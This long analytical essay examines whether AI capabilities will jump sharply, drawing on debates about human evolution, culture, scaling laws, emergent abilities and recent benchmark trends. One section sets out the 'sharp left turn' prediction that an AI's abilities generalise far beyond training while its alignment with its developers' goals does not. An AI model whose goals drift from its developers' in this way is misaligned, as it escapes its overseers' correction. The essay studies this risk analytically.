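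In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examines the 2018 argument and asks why no other animal has advanced culture. He assigns a 45 percent probability to Christiano's explanation that evolution did not select for it, 40 percent to culture being of little use to animals without near-human abilities, and 15 percent to culture being too complex for other animals to acquire.

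If culture is of little use below a certain level of ability, its value could rise abruptly even under steady selection. When each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes along a chain of 1/(1 − *p*) animals on average. At 90 percent accuracy the chain averages ten animals, and at 95 percent it averages twenty. Slightly better memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. The human leap would then reflect how intelligence works, and AI capability might jump in the same way. Ngo also notes that many animals evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, which makes it harder to believe that selection failed to produce a form of culture that would have been useful. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

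Ngo also gives only a 30 percent chance that developers will pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, the idea may cause a bigger jump when they adopt it. Developers also produce most of an AI's abilities indirectly, much as evolution produced scientists. They train the AI on what they can measure and hope that other skills follow, as they did with the language model GPT-3.

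This last point is the most serious because it weakens the contrast between developers and evolution. Christiano's argument requires developers to keep selecting for usefulness, but not to find every good idea. They can still select for usefulness by testing each model and abandoning those that are not useful, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. In that respect his contrast holds, and it makes a leap as large as ours less likely in AI without making smaller leaps unlikely.

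### A gain that might happen only once

Yudkowsky raised the objection from culture himself in 2013. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell each other what they know, so the Moon landing was not the achievement of a single brain. The more of our success came from numbers and shared knowledge, he argues, the less of it came from better brain algorithms, just as the more stocks contributed to a portfolio's 20 percent return, the less bonds can have contributed. If the main gain came from crossing a threshold for accumulating knowledge, an AI might have no similar gain left to make.

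Yudkowsky first answers that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if someone wired their brains together so that they could transfer skills directly. He also suggests that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. We cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another, but AIs could duplicate themselves and share their thoughts.

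He then considers whether the largest gain comes from being able to pass on any thinking at all. If so, a thousand beings that pass on 1 percent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, while a thousand that pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million that pass on 1 percent. The printing press is some evidence against this, because it came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger gains than either.

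Yudkowsky finds it less plausible that humans crossed a final threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything. Just as chimpanzees cannot grasp the number thirty-seven, many people never manage to understand linear algebra. An immortal person with enough paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand without understanding it.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed thresholds, but "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead. This position is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If culture produced most of the gap, the gap shows only that large thresholds can exist, not how much ability a better brain brings. His separate argument from the brain's energy use is unaffected, because it depends on brain growth rather than on what civilisation achieved.

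In a conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo said he had found the human analogy fairly compelling until he looked into the role of culture. Yudkowsky answered that complicated histories often contain thresholds, so we should expect the history of AI to have its own. For example, people can run more and more of an AI, whereas brains cannot grow or merge in this way.

Ngo replied that humans will fill in for whatever AI cannot yet do, which should make AI's effects more gradual. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, so their transition was sharper. This is a good reason to expect smoother progress while people and AI work together, but it becomes weaker as AI takes over whole jobs and leaves people fewer gaps to fill.

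### How much culture contributed

Tests of young children support the view that much of our advantage lies in learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right and the orangutans 59 percent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent.

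A toddler's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so their tie on physical problems weakens the argument from brain size. However, toddlers are still developing, and adults would do much better. The apes also had to learn from and communicate with human experimenters, which may have lowered their social scores. The study suggests that social learning develops early, but it doesn't show how much adult reasoning depends on it.

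Bigger brains and better social learning may also have evolved together. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna and colleagues simulate individuals who are born, learn, sometimes move between groups, and survive or die. Larger brains are a greater biological burden but store more useful knowledge, which individuals can work out alone or learn from others. When there is more knowledge to learn, larger brains are more beneficial, and they let groups keep still more knowledge. Larger groups and longer childhoods can strengthen this feedback.

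Cumulative culture, in which a group knows more than any member could discover alone, appears only under a narrow range of conditions. Individuals must be able to discover things worth copying, others must copy them accurately, and the knowledge must be useful in their environment. Cumulative culture is also more likely when reproduction is not concentrated in a few individuals.

The model complicates both objections. Christiano is right that teachers may gain little from passing on knowledge, but learners benefit immediately, so selection could favour cultural learning long before anyone did science. And if brains and culture each caused the other to grow, we cannot cleanly divide the credit between them. Still, the model is a simulation, and comparisons between real species support its predictions only weakly.

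Large brains did not quickly lead to modern technology. The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people had brains of roughly modern size. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, some 11,500 generations later.

Researchers dispute what happened in between. The archaeologist Richard Klein argues that art, ornaments and more varied tools spread fairly suddenly about 50,000 years ago, perhaps because of a genetic change in the brain. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argue that these behaviours appeared in Africa at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. They attribute the apparent revolution in Europe to people bringing practices that had developed elsewhere.

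If Klein is right, a late genetic change could support the small-change version. The brain's shape was also still changing in this period. The gradual account gives culture and population a larger role. The African finds support this account, though they don't rule out genetic changes along the way. Even if there was a revolution 50,000 years ago, farming came much later, so a new kind of brain can't explain the rise of modern technology by itself. An AI trained on human writing need not face the same delay, because it starts with knowledge that took people thousands of generations to accumulate. But this also means it has already received much of the benefit that culture brought to humans.

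### The sharp left turn

The dispute over culture also matters for AI safety. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training but its alignment will not, where alignment is the match between its goals and what its developers want.

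Soares uses human evolution to support both halves of this prediction. Humans abruptly surpassed other animals in how fast and high they could fly and how much they could carry, though natural selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering. Selection did favour ancestors who spread their genes, but their descendants enjoy food and sex for their own sake and invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

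Jacob Cannell disputes the lesson about alignment in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard, and that many people have consciously cared about having descendants. The size of the human population supports him, but success so far does not show that our goals match what evolution selected for. Whether they match is also a separate question from whether AI's abilities will jump.

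*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the predicted jump. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues that animals lose what they learn when they die, so only genetic change carries over to the next generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope concludes that human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass on what they learned, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

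Pope argues that AI training has no comparable barrier to remove. Developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than into millions of small learners that they delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing their training would save little computation.

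Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that many animals already pass on information through imitation, teaching, hormones and changes to their surroundings. He asks why evolution had not already exploited this if passing on more was so valuable. He suggests that the decisive event may have been when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, which started a new evolutionary process. As with the neutrons, a small change could have been enough to cross the threshold.

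His examples are uneven, since a mother's hormones carry almost nothing she has learned. But imitation alone shows that Pope's barrier was never complete. Pope's explanation still holds if animals lose most of what they learn, but we can no longer be sure that removing this loss explains the whole human leap.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if humans had built civilisation through millions of years of steady improvement, people would rightly count that as evidence for a slow takeoff, so the faster history we observe must be at least slight evidence for a fast one. He is right, but the evidence weakens as we become more confident that Pope has found the cause of the faster progress and that AI lacks it.

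Mowshowitz doubts that AI lacks an equivalent of human cultural transmission. He says AIs that improve other AIs resemble humans who teach each other. Pope accepts that AI research by AIs could produce a fast takeoff, but expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans. Mowshowitz replies that many fast copies of a human-level researcher could still speed up progress enormously. If AI automated only parts of the research at first, the takeoff might last years, but he would still call that a sharp turn.

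Current AI may have a barrier of its own. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, builds a new version of the argument around this limitation in *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025). Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with basically the same brains, and nobody outside the species gave them new training data. But language models have improved because people kept supplying better training and more computing power.

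Byrnes expects the sharp left turn to come when AI can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without such help. He thinks the transition will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

This keeps part of the human analogy without assuming that a slightly better brain produced our whole advantage. Pope's calculation shows that reusing old training would save little, but it leaves out what AIs could learn from their work after training. If a million copies each worked for a day and pooled what they learned, they would have about 2,700 years of experience to build on.

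## Do neural networks improve smoothly or in jumps as they grow?

AI developers routinely enlarge neural networks step by step and test them at each size, which nobody can do with an ape's brain. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, known as parameters, so that the network makes fewer errors. If brains and networks benefit from size in similar ways, experiments on networks could show whether a threefold enlargement can produce a jump in ability.

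### Comparing brains with networks

People who make this comparison usually match synapses with parameters, since both store what the system has learned, and childhood with training time. In Jacob Cannell's model, ability depends on how many operations a brain or network performs per second, times the number of seconds it spends learning. He estimates this total at about 10²⁵ operations for a human (10¹⁶ a second for some thirty years), about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and about 2 × 10²² for a raven.

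Cannell estimates that the human brain gets about ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's. Size accounts for a factor of three, and a longer childhood for a factor of two. That leaves a factor of about 1.7 for differences in design. He thinks the extra scale was enough to start language and cumulative culture. A critic asked why growth beyond the human brain wouldn't lead to something equally important. Cannell answered that bigger minds would gain new skills, but that size alone would not automatically bring another such change.

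Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so if size matters so much, it is odd that they did not reach human-level intelligence first. Carl Shulman suggested in 2021 that they have less use for intelligence. He said that among people, test scores correlate with job success at perhaps 0.6 for scientists and 0.2 for simple manual work. An animal that has no hands or grazes all day should benefit even less. He estimated that if the correlation for elephants and orcas is 0.05 or 0.1, they gain four to ten times less from being intelligent.

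But large animals can also support large brains more easily. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body weight, so a brain of a given size takes a 12 to 16 times smaller share of an elephant's energy than of a person's. On these figures, this share falls by more than the benefit, so the puzzle remains, and Shulman admitted he did not find such explanations fully satisfying. He also pointed to a difference in hardware, since primates and birds pack their neurons more densely, which shortens the distance signals have to travel.

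Yudkowsky raised the same puzzle about earlier animals. If extra neurons reliably produced intelligence, he argued, large dinosaurs should have evolved it long before hominins did. Christiano replied that evolution misses many improvements within its reach. Birds, for example, are clever with tiny brains that use little energy, but primates never evolved such efficient brains. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain algorithms had appeared somewhere between dinosaurs and primates, and that these made extra neurons worth having.

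Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the debate, then asked why the equivalent step in AI should lie in the future, when it might already have come with the invention of neural networks. If so, AI developers would be in the position of early primates, whose brains already had a design that made growth useful. The step from chimpanzee to human would then correspond to more growth of a familiar kind, with adjustments along the way.

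But the comparison is loose. By Cannell's figures, GPT-3 learned from about 80 times as much language as a person does, and it still understood less, so people must get far more out of each sentence. Developers can also enlarge a network without training it for longer, whereas hominin childhoods lengthened as brains grew. And a tripling is a small step in AI, since GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, more than four triplings.

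### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes much better. Loss was proportional to *N* to the power −0.076, so tripling *N* lowers it by 8 percent. For computation the exponent was about −0.05, so a tenfold increase, which is Cannell's figure for the gap between chimpanzees and humans, would lower loss by 11 percent.

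Hoffmann and colleagues revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on bigger models, but Hoffmann's found that training data should grow just as fast. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about as much computation on far less text. They fitted the formula

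loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the error that no model can remove. Tripling *N* removes 31 percent of the middle term and leaves the others alone. For a model with ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, total loss then falls by only about 2.5 percent.

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability, so that single-digit percentage is weaker evidence against the size version than it seems. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. That fall is also 8 percent, yet GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam that GPT-3.5 had failed. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot show what a tripling would do.

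Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can improve abruptly at arithmetic without a visible jump in the loss curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects apparent cases of abrupt improvement and defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. On an exam covering dozens of subjects, models with up to about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

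Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made vision networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough measure.

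If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* tokens right with probability *p* to the power *n*:

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully correct | Hundred-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 80 to 95 percent makes the short answer more than five times as likely to be right but barely helps with the long one. Longer tasks therefore seem to become possible suddenly, one after another, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

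But the harsh measure, which gives no partial credit, is often the one that matters. A bridge design with one fatal error is useless, however good the rest of it is. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in results needn't reflect a jump inside the network, but not that the results themselves will be gradual, which Christiano's forecast about the economy requires.

Later research has not settled on smooth improvement either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly from different random starting points. Around the size where an ability appears, some runs learned it and others did not. The chance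 of success rose gradually as the networks grew, so a developer who trains one model of each size can see a sudden jump that is partly luck. Luck may have played a similar part in human evolution, but we can't tell from only one human species.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's best-known picture of intelligence, from his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, is a long line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Albert Einstein all near the left end. The scale people usually imagine is much shorter and runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He reasons that these two have almost the same brain, so they must be close together compared with the full range of possible intelligence.

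The diagram has no units or dates, but many readers took it to predict that AI would cross the human range very quickly. Christiano forecast the opposite in 2021, saying that AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He expected poor coding assistants to be followed by slightly less poor ones.

The history of computer chess supports Christiano's view. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of a weak club player, and it took another thirty years for a program, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

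Go fits Christiano's view less well. By his own account, Go programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses) and played at the level of strong amateurs in 2012. Five years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points better, which is sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. He explained that few people had worked seriously on Go before, so a well-funded team could find large improvements. That seems right, and it suggests that jumps in general AI will be smaller because the field now attracts enormous investment.

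Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only weakly, because he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had.

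Scores on recent benchmarks have risen even faster. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

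Test scores exaggerate jumps, however, because designers choose problems that current models fail and no score can exceed 100 percent. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the FrontierMath score rose from −2.9 to 3.7 in fourteen months. Even if the log-odds had risen at a constant rate, the ordinary score would have gone from 25 to 75 percent in under five months, so steady progress can look like a leap on any one test.

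Neither test covers the whole human range. Almost nobody can solve any Tier 4 problem, so a model that scores 5 percent is already far above the low end of that range. Ordinary people can do the tasks in ARC-AGI-3, so the rise to 79 percent happened below or around the ordinary human level.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains how the index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, even when models have taken different tests. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The record in November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, which was above the trend. The previous record was 169.

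Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes in a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that even on this steadier measure, progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same new training method at different times. A doubling of speed is important, but it is a far smaller change than the gap between apes and people.

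OpenAI's data show a sharper bend. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' loss on a sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

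This comes close to a test that Shulman proposed to Yudkowsky in 2021. If Yudkowsky was right, Shulman said, he would expect huge kinks in loss on programming or mathematics that came from a single discovery and not from more spending. The discovery would have to matter far more than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI's data show a kink, but they don't show that such a discovery caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, so that two years of ordinary research and several larger training runs arrived almost together. This fits the timing, although gw offers it only as a default that other explanations should have to beat.

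Broader measures of ability also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from the evaluation group METR that models differ in how well they use longer answers. If so, a model could predict text much better without gaining as much on tests that reward long reasoning.

In mathematics, AI went from GPT-3.5, which often got arithmetic wrong in 2022, to what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in 2026. That took four years, much less time than comparable progress in chess, but much more than the weeks or hours in which Yudkowsky once expected a fast takeoff. In 2025 he agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the idiot's level to Einstein's. He added that AI had arguably reached the idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1, and that the delay was still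 under 7 percent of AI's 75-year history.

His defenders say that language models reached a roughly human level quickly by imitating human writing, then slowed because there is much less writing by geniuses to imitate. An AI that learned in another way might not slow down there. That could be true, but then the diagram doesn't apply to the AI we have. Language models also know more than any person but fail at some things most people find easy, so a single line is a poor way to represent their abilities.

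### Size or algorithms

These gains over time don't show the effect of size alone, because developers also change the design, data and training method from one year to the next. To isolate that effect, researchers have to change only the number of parameters and hold the rest fixed, as scaling-law experiments do.

Neural networks have relied less on size than many people assume. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about ten times Cannell's estimate for a human brain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as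 efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms have the same effect as tripling computation roughly every seven months.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. This is more like the effect of better schooling than of a larger brain.

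This fits Yudkowsky's 2013 view that algorithms mattered more than size in human evolution. But the effects of algorithms and size are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small models and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computation. A developer who only trained small models might never notice that the design was worth using. Kaplan also still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

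AI's algorithmic progress is also better evidence that algorithms matter than it is for the small-change version, because it has come from many improvements that thousands of researchers made and tested at great expense. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if GPT-style models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, this would be evidence that human and chimpanzee brains differ in kind. Reinforcement learning brought large gains but did not settle that question, because it changed the models' training more than their architecture.
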